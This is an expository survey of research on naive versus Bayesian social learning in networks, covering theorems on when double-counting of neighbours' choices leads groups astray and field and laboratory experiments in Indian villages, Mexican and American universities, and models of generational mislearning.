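In the more familiar case, signals for A and B are equally strong, and a naive person follows the majority of the actions she sees, including her own. Suppose that 11 people form a ring and each sees the person on either side. Nine start with A, and two adjacent people start with B. Each of the two sees two Bs and one A, so she stays with B. Their other neighbours see two As and one B, so they stay with A. Nobody ever changes, although if signals are right two times in three, the first choices together imply odds of 128 to 1 in favour of A. The two dissenters keep treating each other's choice as new evidence,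 although they have learned nothing new from it since the first period.

Mueller-Frank and Neri's Proposition 2 covers such cases. Learning fails if a network contains a group that is too small to be decisive overall but whose members make up a decisive share of what each of them sees. In the ring, the decisive share is 6/11, and the pair makes up 2/3 of what each member sees.

The ring agrees on A only if no two adjacent people start with B, and on B only if no two adjacent people start with A. With the same signals, all 11 people end up with the better option in 36 percent of cases and with the worse one in 1 percent, and they stay divided in the other 63 percent. If they could all see one another, they would all adopt the majority's first choice from the second period on, and they would be right 88 percent of the time.

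Even so, people in the ring gain from watching their neighbours. On average, 76 percent end up with the better option, compared with 67 percent who start with it. The ring fails the strict test because passing requires unanimity after every possible start.

Some groups never settle. In a ring of ten people where actions A and B alternate, each person disagrees with both neighbours, so all ten switch every period.

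### Why distance defeats the rule

Theorem 3 concerns monotone environments, meaning that if one group's first choices favour A and another group's do too, the two groups' first choices combined must also favour A. There, a naive person chooses A whenever its share among the actions she sees reaches a threshold. By the theorem, without contagion, naive inference fails on every network with a diameter above 4, where the diameter is the number of links between the two people furthest apart. The ring of 11 has a diameter of 5.

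A ring that starts with AAAAABBABBB, where A leads six to five, illustrates the idea of the proof. The person in eighth place has a B on either side and switches to B. Nobody else changes, so B takes a permanent lead of six to five.

In general, suppose A has just enough first-period support to be the better option, and one of its supporters is more than two links away from all the others. She and her neighbours each see only one A. They must all choose B next, because a rule that let people keep an action they see only once would allow a lone dissenter to block agreement forever. The other supporters of A cannot make up for this loss by winning people over elsewhere. If they could, they would also do so when the isolated person had started with B, and would then overturn first choices that favoured B. Support for A therefore falls below the threshold, and people who remember only the last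 period cannot know that it was ever higher. Any network with a diameter above 4 can contain such an isolated supporter.

A small diameter does not guarantee that naive inference works. With equally strong signals, it works in a group of five where three people see everyone and the other two see only those three. It fails on larger stars, although their diameter is also 2.

Naive people can also agree unanimously on the wrong option. Mueller-Frank and Neri describe this case in general terms, and the earlier asymmetric signals give an example. Suppose 100 people form a ring, and one starts with B while the rest start with A. Each neighbour of the person who chose B sees one B and two As, calculates odds of 8.3 to 1 in favour of B, and switches. B then spreads by one person in each direction every period until everyone has chosen it, although the first choices together favour A by about 1,250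 to 1. When A is better, a ring of 100 people ends up unanimous for B 63 percent of the time. Someone who saw all the first choices would choose B only if at least four people had started with it, and would wrongly choose B 2 percent of the time.

### Rules that use the network and change over time

Mueller-Frank and Neri then assume that people know the whole network and can treat neighbours differently according to their position. Theorem 4 states that this does not help in monotone environments as long as the rule stays the same over time. On a star without contagion, the people at the edge would have to copy the centre. If the centre starts with the worse option, everyone at the edge has copied it by the second period, and only the centre, who saw all the first choices, has the better one. A rule that depends only on the latest actions must treat this situation like a first period in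 which just one person chose that option. It handles both situations correctly only if one such choice always determines the outcome, which again requires contagion.

A star network is easy if the rule can change over time. In the second period, the centre chooses the best option while everyone else repeats their own first choice. In the third, they all copy the centre.

Theorem 5 extends this to any network of n people that contains a core of m people who can all see one another, if

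m ≥ ln n / ln 2 + 1.

The core's members use their choices between A and B as a code to count how many people started with A. At any moment, m − 1 of its m members can display 2^(m−1) different patterns, which is enough to record the count. People outside the core pass their first choices towards it, one at a time. The remaining core member relays each one to the others, who update the count. When the count is complete, the core switches to the best option and everyone else copies it.

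A network of 11 people needs a core of five, which a ring lacks because it has only pairs. A network of a billion needs a core of only 31. But people would have to spend a very long time choosing options they thought worse, and each would need to know exactly whose first choice to pass on and when. The theorem establishes that binary choices can carry the information, though it is a far less plausible description of how people might behave than naive inference.

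### How much the favourable result is worth

Mueller-Frank and Neri call Theorem 2 a normative foundation for naive inference. The theorem is correct, but it defends the rule only where the rule's characteristic mistake, counting the same evidence many times, is harmless. The mistake changes nothing in a contagion environment because a single B is decisive, whether it came from a signal or from copying, and no number of repeated As can outweigh it.

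Elsewhere, Theorem 1 rules out success for every rule that satisfies the axioms, so the strict test provides no reason to prefer naive inference to the alternatives. The test does not distinguish a rule that fails on a few unusual networks from one that fails on most.

The result also assumes that people respond to the same observations in the same way every time. *Sequential Naive Learning*, a 2021 paper on people who decide one after another, combines averaging with probability matching, in which someone who is 70 percent sure of A chooses it 70 percent of the time. Groups that follow this rule learn the truth in the long run even when signals have bounded strength. Choosing randomly makes each person more likely to be wrong, but it lets observers learn how sure others are.

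### When people speak one at a time

The model in *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) leads to almost the opposite ranking of networks. At first, nobody has stated an opinion. At each step, a randomly chosen person adopts the majority opinion among her neighbours who have spoken, and uses her own signal only to break a tie. She relies on her signal less than a naive person would, since she copies a neighbour who contradicts it even if no other neighbour has spoken.

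If everyone can see everyone and people act one at a time, the whole group copies the first person to act. With signals that are right two times in three, the group is also right only two times in three, however large it is. When people act simultaneously, they all reveal their signals before anyone can copy. *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees* (2019) notes that the chance of a wrong consensus in a fully connected group then shrinks exponentially with the group's size.

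A large star network does well in this model because many people at the edge usually speak before the centre does. In a large ring, most people end up right, but pairs of neighbours who share a wrong signal and speak early stay wrong, much like the two dissenters among the 11.

Feldman and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a group becomes almost certain to reach the correct consensus as it grows, if nobody has more than a fixed number of links and no part of the network is poorly connected to the rest. Having few links per person keeps early opinions mostly independent, and good connections then let the majority opinion spread. Such networks can have diameters far above 4. Mueller-Frank and Neri explain that the two results differ partly because Theorem 3 requires the group to succeed whatever the first choices are, while Feldman and colleagues allow failures that become less likely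 as the group grows.

The theorem is of little use for groups of realistic size. The bound on the probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/(ln ln n)², and ln ln n is only about 3 for a billion people. The proof also multiplies the bound by a constant of about a thousand. The network must be extremely well connected too. If signals are right two times in three, some people in a large network need more than a thousand links.

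A low average number of links does not rule out a wrong consensus either. Feldman and colleagues describe a network with a fully connected central group, each of whose members has a few followers with no other links. Members of the central group tend to copy whichever of them speaks first. With the same signals, this network can reach a unanimous wrong opinion at least 11 percent of the time, however large it grows.

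### Stating opinions instead of choosing

People lose less information when they can state numbers. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010), everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of some quantity and repeatedly replaces it with an average of her neighbours' estimates, following DeGroot's rule. If opinions converge on a connected network, they converge to

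s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is person i's first estimate and sᵢ is her influence. The influences sum to one. Golub and Jackson prove that large societies converge to the truth if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero.

When links run both ways and people give equal weight to everyone they listen to, including themselves, each person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to. In the ring of 11, each person therefore has an influence of 1/11, and the group ends up with the average of its first estimates. The two neighbours who blocked agreement on A or B would now only shift that average. On a large star, the centre has about a third of the influence, so the error in her first estimate still affects the final one, however large the group.

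Averaging does not determine how confident people should be. If members of the ring stated probabilities and combined them naively, each would add her two neighbours' log odds to her own every period, so the group's total would triple each period. Everyone would eventually become certain of whichever option the pooled signals favour. If each signal is right two times in three, a six-to-five split justifies only 67 percent confidence, but it would still lead to certainty. Overall, the group would become certain of the wrong option 12 percent of the time.

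Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018) also study people who repeatedly state their beliefs. In Mueller-Frank and Neri's summary, the paper derives two kinds of rule from axioms, one that averages beliefs and one that adds weighted log odds. The paper then examines what people learn when new private signals arrive every period. Eyster and Rabin's three naive people also receive signals forever, yet they can become certain of the wrong state.

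In *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, Levy and Razin (2018) propose another rule for combining beliefs, which agrees with Bayes' rule whenever people's information is independent. They use it to study what happens when people neglect correlation. Like naive inference, the rule starts from a calculation that is correct for a first exchange of opinions.

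### The difficulty of being rational

Rational people would do better than naive ones in most of these networks. If chains of links run in both directions between any two people, rational people eventually choose the same action or become indifferent. In large networks where all links run both ways and signals vary continuously, that action is almost surely right. But even rational groups can learn slowly. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) proves that a group of any size never learns more than ten times as fast as one person alone.

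The calculations are the main obstacle to rational inference. In the second period, a rational person only has to add her neighbours' log odds to her own, as a naive person does. From the third period on, she has to work out what her neighbours saw. One method is to list every possible combination of signals and cross out those that contradict what she has observed. With two possible signals each, the list has 2,048 entries for 11 people and more than a quadrillion for 50.

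Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, prove that working out what a Bayesian should believe is NP-hard from the third period on, so probably no shortcut works on every network. A fast general method would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. One of these is to find a small set of points in a graph that touches every link. Hązła and colleagues turn any such graph into a network of people in which one person should be almost certain of one state if a small enough set exists, and almost certain of the other if every such set must contain nearly all the points. Even a rough estimate of what she should believe would distinguish these two cases, so computing one is also hard.

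*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) uses longer exchanges of opinion to extend the result to a class of problems that is probably harder still.

These results concern the worst case, and Hązła and colleagues do not suggest that such networks are common. If everyone sees all the people her neighbours see, a rational person can find her best action quickly. The hardness results are a good reason to doubt that people in large, irregular networks are fully rational, but they give no reason to prefer naive inference to averaging or following the majority, which are just as easy to apply.

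## Evidence from people who learn repeatedly in networks

Rational inference in a network is hard for economists to calculate too, so most experiments on repeated learning have used groups of three to seven people. These are small enough for researchers to work out what a rational person would choose after each possible history.

For *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) recruited 665 people from 19 villages in Karnataka, in southern India, in 2011 and 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. Both samples played the same game in groups of seven. Each participant received a private signal about which of two bags of balls the experimenters had picked, and the signal was correct with probability 5/7. Everyone guessed at the same time, saw the guesses of their neighbours in the network and guessed again, for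 six rounds on average. Villagers could earn just under a day's wage.

Each participant had a map of the whole network with her own position marked, and kept a record of every guess her neighbours had made, so she did not have to rely on memory or imagine who could see whom. She did not know who the others were and could not talk to them.

### One rule, two interpretations

Chandrasekhar and colleagues assume that every participant is one of two types. Bayesians reason correctly and know how common each type is. The others follow the majority of the latest guesses they can see, including their own, and repeat their own guess after a tie. They are called DeGroot types because they act as if they averaged the guesses as 0s and 1s and rounded the result.

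Signals for the two options are equally strong in this game, so a naive person follows the majority too. If there is a tie, she is indifferent between repeating her own guess and changing it. Evidence for the majority rule in these experiments therefore supports naive inference and averaging equally well.

Asking people how sure they are would separate the two, because only a naive person becomes surer when others agree with her. Using signals that are stronger for one option than the other would also separate them, because a naive person would then sometimes side with a minority.

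### Guesses that only a naive person would make

Bayesian and naive people both follow their own signals in the first round and the local majority in the second. To tell them apart from the third round on, Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for situations in which the network map and the record of guesses should have led a Bayesian to guess differently from a naive person.

One such situation involves a clan, a group of at least two people who each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. The two dissenters in the ring of 11 were a clan. As another example, suppose three of the seven participants all see one another, and one of them also sees two outsiders. The three start with A and the other four with B. The person with outside links counts three A guesses, including her own, and two B guesses, so she stays with A if she is naive. Her two companions see only A guesses,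 so all three are stuck on A, although the seven signals together favour B. A rational person in her position would also study how the outsiders reacted, and might work out that B had more support than she could see.

In other cases, a participant already knew the answer. If she and three neighbours all guessed A in the first round, at least four of the seven signals favoured A, assuming that first guesses revealed signals. Nothing later should have changed her mind, but a naive person would switch to B as soon as her three neighbours did.

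| Behaviour that a group of Bayesians would never show | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays united on a wrong guess | 94.6% of 74 cases | 30.3% of 33 |
| A person does not copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% of 140 | 54.5% of 112 |
| She reacts to a neighbour who can have nothing new to tell her | 93.1% of 159 | 61.4% of 57 |
| She follows a new majority although she knows what most signals were | 94.5% of 73 | 60.0% of 35 |

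The clan figures alone would be weak evidence, because people who never changed their minds would also stay stuck. But stubbornness cannot explain the last row, where participants changed a guess they had good reason to keep.

The figures on copying are harder to interpret. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) showed that the original condition for copying was too weak. If a neighbour sees everything a rational person sees and more, she should copy him only if he is also better informed than her other neighbours. Even then, copying is right only if everyone is known to be Bayesian, so a Bayesian student surrounded by naive ones could have good reason not to copy.

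### How many people are naive?

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the share of Bayesians that best explained the whole sequence of guesses, which was 10 percent for the villagers and 50 percent for the students. Both estimates are rough, since their standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of 0 to 35 percent for the villagers and 14 to 86 percent for the students. The difference between the two estimates is not quite significant at the usual level, but the samples differ much more clearly in how often clans stayed stuck.

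Another problem is that people in the model never expect others to make mistakes, although real participants made many. In the second round, when both types should follow a clear local majority, 13 percent of guesses went against it. Someone who knew this could reasonably pay attention to a neighbour with no new information, because the neighbour's later guesses might reveal that his first was a mistake. Some of the behaviour in the table may therefore be sensible. Chandrasekhar and colleagues could not test this because the calculation would take too long. They estimated that a version allowing for mistakes would take 377 million years if the ordinary Bayesian calculation took one second.

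Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60 percent of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of households ended up stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45 percent did. If villagers also learn this way outside the experiment, farmers could keep an inferior technology even after most of the village had received good information about a better one.

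### Does it help to know the network?

*Quasi-Bayesian Observational Learning* (Neri, 2014) reported strong evidence for naive inference from a laboratory network experiment. The experiment also appeared in the 2015 version by Mueller-Frank and Neri, *A General Model of Boundedly Rational Observational Learning*, but their 2021 article contains only the theory. According to Agranov and colleagues, the networks had five or seven members, signals were right two times in three, and participants knew who their own neighbours were but not how the rest of the network was connected.

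Group outcomes are weak evidence of which rule people used. When five people could all see one another, 70 percent of groups agreed unanimously on the option that most signals favoured. Naive inference, rational inference and majority voting all predict this outcome every time, so none of them explains the other 30 percent. On a star of five people, the figure was 46.5 percent. Someone at the edge of a star who disagrees with the centre sees one guess for each option, which leaves a naive person undecided. If all such people kept their own guess, only 21 percent of groups would agree on the right option, so many participants must have copied the centre. A naive person could do this to break the tie, and a rational person could do it because she suspected that the centre saw more than she did.

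Grimm and Mengel, whose experiment Agranov and colleagues summarise, varied what participants knew about their network. Groups of seven played on a star, a circle or a kite-shaped network, and exactly four of the seven signals were correct. Some participants knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many links people had, and others saw the whole map. A purely naive person would behave the same way whatever they knew about the network. Participants' behaviour changed with the information, which counts against pure naivety.

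Yet even people who had the full map of the network did not guess rationally. The naive rule predicted individual guesses better than the Bayesian model did, and the two did about equally well at predicting whole groups. In networks where rational people would all have reached the right answer, only 27 percent of groups did.

Grimm and Mengel found that a modified rule fitted better than either. Under this rule, people whose neighbours see one another rely more on their own signals and less on all their neighbours. This allows crudely for the information that such neighbours repeat, because it discounts all of them equally instead of subtracting what they share. In a brain-imaging study by Jiang and colleagues, participants' brain activity indicated that, from the third round on, they gave more weight to guesses from well-connected neighbours.

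People could also reason correctly about the part of the network they know and ignore the rest. Li and Tan, in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, study people who know their neighbours and the links among them, and who treat this small network as the whole. These people learn correctly when the network is a tree-like chain of cliques, groups whose members all see one another. They can fail when circles of people interlock, however many correct signals there are. A chain of cliques can still mislead naive people who only exchange guesses, because each clique can be a clan. Villages that form such groups to share risks would therefore avoid the errors Li and Tan describe, but could still go wrong if their members were naive.

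### From three people to forty

People look most rational in the smallest groups. In an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv with three-person networks, a Bayesian model fitted the guesses well once it allowed for people making mistakes and expecting others to make them. The naive rule did better in the largest groups. In *Learning in Canonical Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied three 40-person networks: one with random links, one divided into loosely connected communities, and a "Royal Family" network in which a few people had very many links. Agranov and colleagues report, based mainly on results for whole groups, that the naive model fitted much better than the Bayesian one. No group ever agreed unanimously on the right answer, and in 26 percent of games fewer people were right at the end than had started with a correct signal.

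A large group can do poorly because its members double count or because they ignore their neighbours, which also wastes information. Agranov and colleagues checked which was happening by following what people in each network position did. Their networks had 18 members, and participants saw the full network map and all their neighbours' past guesses on screen. Signals were right 70 percent of the time, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed a guess for three rounds.

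Problems began in the second round, before naive and rational inference differ. More than 92 percent of first guesses matched the guesser's signal, so neighbours' first guesses were good evidence. But people whose own guess was in the local minority stuck with it too often, though less often when the majority was larger. The same habit may lie behind the 13 percent error rate in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' second round. With signals right five times in seven, only 20 to 25 percent of people who see two or four others start in the local minority, so this error rate could mean that about half of them or more kept their first guess.

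From the third round on, many participants should have copied a better-informed neighbour but did not. In one network, nine people all saw one another's guesses, and one of them, the gatekeeper, was also the only contact of nine others. The gatekeeper saw all 18 first guesses, so everyone else should have copied her second guess. A naive member of the central group would give it no more weight than any of the other eight guesses she saw. But according to Agranov and colleagues, naive inference does not explain the low rate of copying. People copied more readily when the gatekeeper had just changed her guess, which showed that she was taking others' guesses into account.

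To test whether distrust was the reason, they repeated the game with a gatekeeper who received no signal, and told everyone so. This removed more than 70 percent of the errors that gatekeepers had made in the original sessions when their own signal was in the minority. Other participants also copied the gatekeeper more often. The group did better even though it had one signal fewer, because the gatekeeper no longer had her own guess to defend and the others had less reason to suspect her of doing so.

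Agranov and colleagues conclude that neither model describes their participants. Adding noise to the Bayesian model, letting people in the naive model put extra weight on themselves, or mixing Bayesian and naive people did not fix the poor fit. It is therefore risky to take Chandrasekhar and colleagues' shares of 10 and 50 percent literally, because a model with only two types assigns every participant to one of them, including those who do something else.

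### A treasure hunt among students

The strongest evidence against double counting comes from people who could talk to one another. *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015) reports an experiment that tracked how information spread among 789 students in their last two years at a private American university. In May 2006, the students played an online game in which they had to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. The website gave each student a suggested answer to each question and said that most participants, but not all, had received the correct one. Students had four days to talk to one another and revise their answers, and anyone who got all three right won cinema tickets. Whenever they logged in, they reported whom they had talked to about the game.

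The suggestions were correct 55 percent of the time, and the students' answers were correct 61.3 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by 10.3 percentage points among students with at least one reported conversation and by 2.7 points among the rest. A conversation partner's suggestion had about 40 percent as much influence on a student's answer as her own suggestion, and the suggestion of a partner's partner had about 10 percent as much. Suggestions from further away had no measurable effect.

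Mobius and colleagues then looked for double counting. Suppose Maria gives a suggestion to both Ana and Tom, and Tom passes it on to Ana. A naive Ana would count it twice. If students were naive, a person's suggestion should have had more influence on a listener when more paths led from that person to the listener.

Extra paths made no difference to the influence of direct partners, but the influence of partners of partners grew with the number of paths. People often failed to pass on what they had heard, which could produce this growth without double counting. If each go-between passes on a suggestion one time in four, it reaches the listener 25 percent of the time through one go-between and 44 percent of the time through two. Its average influence then rises by three quarters even if nobody counts it twice. A direct partner has already delivered her suggestion, so extra paths add nothing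 for a listener who remembers where it came from.

To compare the explanations, Mobius and colleagues built a model with a parameter λ. At λ = 0, people pass on each suggestion with the name of the person who first received it, so they never count it twice. At λ = 1, the naive model, they count it once for every path by which it reaches them. In both cases, information can get lost on the way. The estimate of λ was very close to zero and precise enough to reject the naive model. A second method, which used every decision in the data, gave an even more precise estimate near zero.

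Unlike Eyster and Rabin's rule, which concerns actions, the naive rule in this model concerns messages. A student who hears "the website suggested Caesar to Maria" learns a signal directly and doesn't have to infer it from an action. The result therefore does not show that the students would have interpreted one another's guesses correctly if they had seen only the guesses. They also had few chances to double count, because most information travelled no further than two steps.

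### Names, maps and conversation

The villagers studied by Chandrasekhar and colleagues had a map of the network and still behaved almost entirely like naive learners, so a map is clearly not enough to prevent double counting. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Corazzini and co-authors in which groups of four exchanged exact numbers to estimate the average of their signals. Their estimates still gave repeated information too much weight, so the coarseness of a guess between two options is not the only cause of double counting.

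Naming sources is a more plausible remedy. Participants in the guessing games knew who had made each guess, but a guess in the fourth round didn't show whose signals it was based on. If Tom names Maria as his source, Ana can recognise evidence she has already heard without working out how Tom thinks. People can name their sources when they talk, but they may not. If Tom says only that he believes it was Caesar, Ana learns no more than she would from watching him fill in his answer.

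The amount of conversation may matter as well. Mobius and colleagues suggest that sources' names get lost when information travels far, and that many reports are hard to keep apart, so people would make the largest errors about the subjects they discuss most. None of these experiments varied only how much people talked, or only whether they could name their sources. The treasure hunt also differed from the village games in its participants as well as its method of communication. Education or familiarity with such tasks could explain part of the contrast, given how differently Mexican students and Indian villagers played the same game.

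The uncertainty affects practical advice. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend village meetings and other conversations across groups, because outside contacts can correct a mistake shared by a clan. But more conversation would also expose people to more repeated opinions, which they could mistake for new evidence unless speakers say where they heard them.

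## More options, later generations and other mistaken beliefs

In the lines of decision makers described so far, naive people go wrong because the first few signals happen to mislead them. If thousands of people acted independently at the start, their combined signals would almost never be misleading, so a naive society with two possible states and shared preferences would learn the truth. In *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, first circulated in 2015, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin show that this no longer holds when there are more than two states or when preferences differ. In some of these cases, naive people are certain to end up with a false belief, however good the early evidence was.

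### Generations that unlearn the truth

In their model, a large new generation acts in each period. Everyone has a private signal of limited strength and sees how many members of the previous generation chose each action. Generation 1 has only its signals, but the share of its members choosing each action reveals the state to Generation 2, whose members then act with near certainty. A rational Generation 3 would understand this and adopt Generation 2's belief. A naive Generation 3 thinks that each member of Generation 2 acted on a private signal, so it asks which state would have produced the observed choices from private signals alone.

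Let P_ω(m) be the share of people who would choose action m on private signals alone in state ω, and let T(m) be the share that naive observers see. If N people acted independently, the log probability of their choices in state ω would be

N · Σ T(m) ln P_ω(m),

plus a term that is the same for every state. When N is large, naive observers become almost certain of whichever state makes this sum largest. They can therefore stay confident in a state only if the choices of people who are certain of it fit that state better than any other. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a state that fails this test "abandoned", because naive people never settle on it even when it is true.

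Their main example concerns a new seed that suits either salty or low-salt soil. It earns a farmer v on the right soil and loses her v on the wrong one, while her usual seed earns nothing extra. Seventy percent of farmers have salty soil, and each knows her own soil type. Half of all farmers have private evidence about which soil the seed suits, and this evidence is right 80 percent of the time. The others keep their usual seed unless they learn something from their neighbours.

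| Share of farmers who plant the new seed | If it suits low-salt soil | If it suits salty soil |
|---|---|---|
| When they rely on private evidence | 19% | 31% |
| When they know which soil it suits | 30% | 70% |

Suppose the seed suits low-salt soil. In Generation 1, 19 percent of farmers plant it, and Generation 2 correctly infers which soil it suits. All the farmers with low-salt soil then plant it, so the share rises to 30 percent. Generation 3 expects 19 percent if the seed suits low-salt soil and 31 percent if it suits salty soil, so it concludes that the seed suits salty soil. In a village of 1,000, it would put the odds in favor of that conclusion at about a quadrillion to one. The 70 percent of farmers with salty soil now plant the seed. That share exceeds both predictions but is closer to 31 percent, so every later generation makes the same mistake.

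The average farmer gains 0.05v in Generation 1 and 0.30v in Generation 2, then loses 0.70v in every later generation. The mistake disappears if more than about 61 percent of farmers have private evidence, because adoption in Generation 1 is then closer to what fully informed farmers would do. The model assumes that people see what the previous generation chose but not the results. Real farmers could look at their neighbours' harvests, so the example fits best where results arrive late or stay private.

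Large generations simplify the argument, but states can be abandoned without them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin prove that people who act one at a time and see all earlier choices never settle on an abandoned state either. Early bad luck can also lead these people away from states that a large generation would have learned correctly.

Naive inference doesn't always produce lasting certainty, because people's beliefs sometimes never settle. In another example, which Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call contrived, a market receives fresh goods on the same day each week. Shoppers want to come on that day. Coming a day late is almost as good, but coming early is useless, so most shoppers who are unsure come the day after they think the delivery arrives. Shoppers who know the day come on the day itself. If the delivery is on Thursday, the second week's shoppers all come on Thursday, and naive observers infer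 that the goods arrived on Wednesday. The next crowd comes on Wednesday, from which observers infer a Tuesday delivery, and the belief keeps moving back through the week.

### Overrating the best option

When people choose between options of unknown quality, naive inference exaggerates the differences in quality. In an example from the 2016 version of the paper, project A pays $500 or $1,000 and project B pays $0 or $700, with each amount equally likely. When investors rely only on their private signals, the share who choose A rises with its advantage over B and exceeds half only if A is better.

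| True payoffs of A and B | Better project | What naive investors come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $0 | A, by $1,000 | $1,000 and $0 |
| $500 and $0 | A, by $500 | $1,000 and $0 |
| $1,000 and $700 | A, by $300 | $1,000 and $0 |
| $500 and $700 | B, by $200 | $500 and $700 |

Whenever A is better, all of Generation 2 chooses it. Generation 3 reads this as thousands of private signals in favour of A, and concludes that A's advantage is the largest possible, because that state is the most likely to produce so many. Investors still pick the right project, so the exaggeration does them no harm unless they have to pay for their choice. If the true payoffs are $1,000 and $700, A is worth $300 more than B, but a naive investor would give up as much as $1,000, in money or in time spent waiting, to get A instead of B.

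The result holds for any number of options whose qualities are independent, provided that better signals always indicate higher quality. Naive people come to believe that the best option is as good as it could be and that all the others are as bad as they could be. Five options with three quality levels each have 243 possible states, but a naive society can settle on only five of them.

Having many options can even lead people to take a useless treatment. Suppose patients receive good news about a treatment half the time if it works and a tenth of the time if it doesn't. None of the treatments works, but treatment A is slightly less bad than the others. Mildly ill patients take a treatment only if they have good news about one. Desperate patients always take something, and they choose A unless their only good news is about other treatments. Once Generation 2 knows the truth, the mildly ill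 take nothing and the desperate all choose A.

A naive observer treats each mildly ill patient who abstains as evidence of 1.8 to 1 against A. How much she learns from a desperate patient depends on the number of treatments. If A is the only one, desperate patients would take it anyway, so she learns nothing from their choices. With ten treatments, she treats each desperate patient who chooses A as evidence of 1.5 to 1 that it works, and with 50 the figure is 4.8 to 1. If 30 percent of patients are desperate, the abstentions outweigh the desperate patients' choices when there are ten treatments. When there are 50, the desperate patients' agreement on A outweighs the abstentions, and from then on everyone takes A.

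Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin state that enough options produce this result however small the desperate minority is. But in the example the minority must exceed about 27 percent, because one patient's choice of A is never stronger evidence than 5 to 1. A smaller minority is enough only if patients sometimes receive much stronger news, or if no news would persuade the mildly ill to try a treatment, so that their abstaining is not evidence about that treatment.

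The 2016 version also finds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of private signals when they don't know it. The 2022 abstract and outline leave this result out. When everyone makes the same choice, a naive observer concludes that everyone must have had excellent information. She might then trust a single doctor or financial adviser too much, even though the profession's agreement came from pooling many weak signals.

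### Investors, prices and queues

In Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin's investment model, a small first adjustment can grow. Investors divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky asset with an unknown average extra return, and they see what share of its wealth the previous generation put into the risky asset. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which investors expected an extra return of 4 percent but the true figure is 3 percent. It assumes that private signals are as informative as the prior, that yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that investors would put everything into the risky asset only if they expected an extra return of at least 10 percent.

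| Generation | Extra return it believes in | Share of wealth in the risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% on average | 66% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 65% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 58% |
| 5 | −0.5% | 48% |
| 6 | −4.5% | 27% |
| 7 | −12.8% | 0% |

Generation 2 knows the truth and correctly invests a little less than Generation 1. Generation 3 thinks Generation 2 started out expecting an extra return of 4 percent and had only weak signals, so it infers from Generation 2's investment of just 65 percent that those signals were unfavorable. Each generation repeats this inference and invests less than the one before. Rational investors would stay at 65 percent. If the true extra return had been above about 3.5 percent, naive investors would instead have ended up with everything in the risky asset.

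Prices are fixed in this model. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin expect that flexible prices would rise and fall with these beliefs and create bubbles, and they cite a 2021 analysis by Bastianello and Fontanier that supports this. They also cite work by Glaeser and Nathanson suggesting that momentum in house prices comes partly from buyers who draw naive inferences from past prices. House-price trends can have many other causes, so this is weak evidence for the investment model in particular.

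Eyster and Rabin only sketched their earlier results on markets with adjusting prices and on restaurant queues, but a queue could help rational diners and mislead naive ones. As a herd lengthens one queue, the wait eventually offsets the evidence in that restaurant's favour. Diners then choose by their own signals, so their choices become informative again. A naive diner thinks the longer queue reflects more private signals, which can make the wait seem worthwhile.

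Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin also conjecture that naive inference would produce too much pessimism in markets where investors can choose when to act, though they have not worked out the model. Sensible investors with good signals may wait to see what others do. A naive observer expects anyone with a good signal to invest at once, so she takes the slow start as bad news.

### Misjudging how many people act alone

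Naive inference is the extreme case of a more general mistake about how much other people learn from one another. In *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016), people choose in turn between two options. Some see all the earlier choices, while the rest act only on their private signals. Those who see earlier choices know that both kinds of people exist but may misjudge the share of each. Naive observers think everyone else acts only on private signals.

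Let u be the true share of people who act alone, v the share that observers believe in, and α the probability that someone acting alone chooses the better option. Suppose B is better but all the observers have become almost certain of A. A choice of B can now come only from someone acting alone, and it lowers the log odds on A by ln(α/(1−α)). A choice of A raises them by the logarithm of the ratio (1 − v(1−α))/(1 − vα). The wrong belief can last if the log odds on A still rise on average:

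(1 − uα) · ln[(1 − v(1−α))/(1 − vα)] > uα · ln(α/(1−α)).

A similar condition determines whether a correct belief can last. The next table gives the results for α = 0.75.

| True share acting alone | Wrong herds are possible if observers believe in | Everyone who watches learns the truth | Beliefs never settle if observers believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 16% | between 5.5% and 16% | less than 5.5% |
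| 50% | more than 78% | between 27% and 78% | less than 27% |
| 70% | no share, however high | 38% or more | less than 38% |

An observer who overestimates the share of people who act only on their own information counts each choice of A as new evidence, so her confidence becomes hard to change. If she underestimates that share, she thinks that choices agreeing with the majority are copying and that any contrary choice must reflect an unusually strong signal. A few contrary choices are then enough to overturn a correct belief, and the group keeps switching between the options.

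Even fully naive observers learn the truth when more than two thirds of people act alone (last row of the table), because independent choices keep arriving fast enough to correct them. In Eyster and Rabin's setting, by contrast, a small naive minority could become certain of the wrong state, because people state exact beliefs and one overconfident statement can outweigh many independent ones. In Bohren's model, a naive observer gives every choice the same limited weight, however confident the person who made it was.

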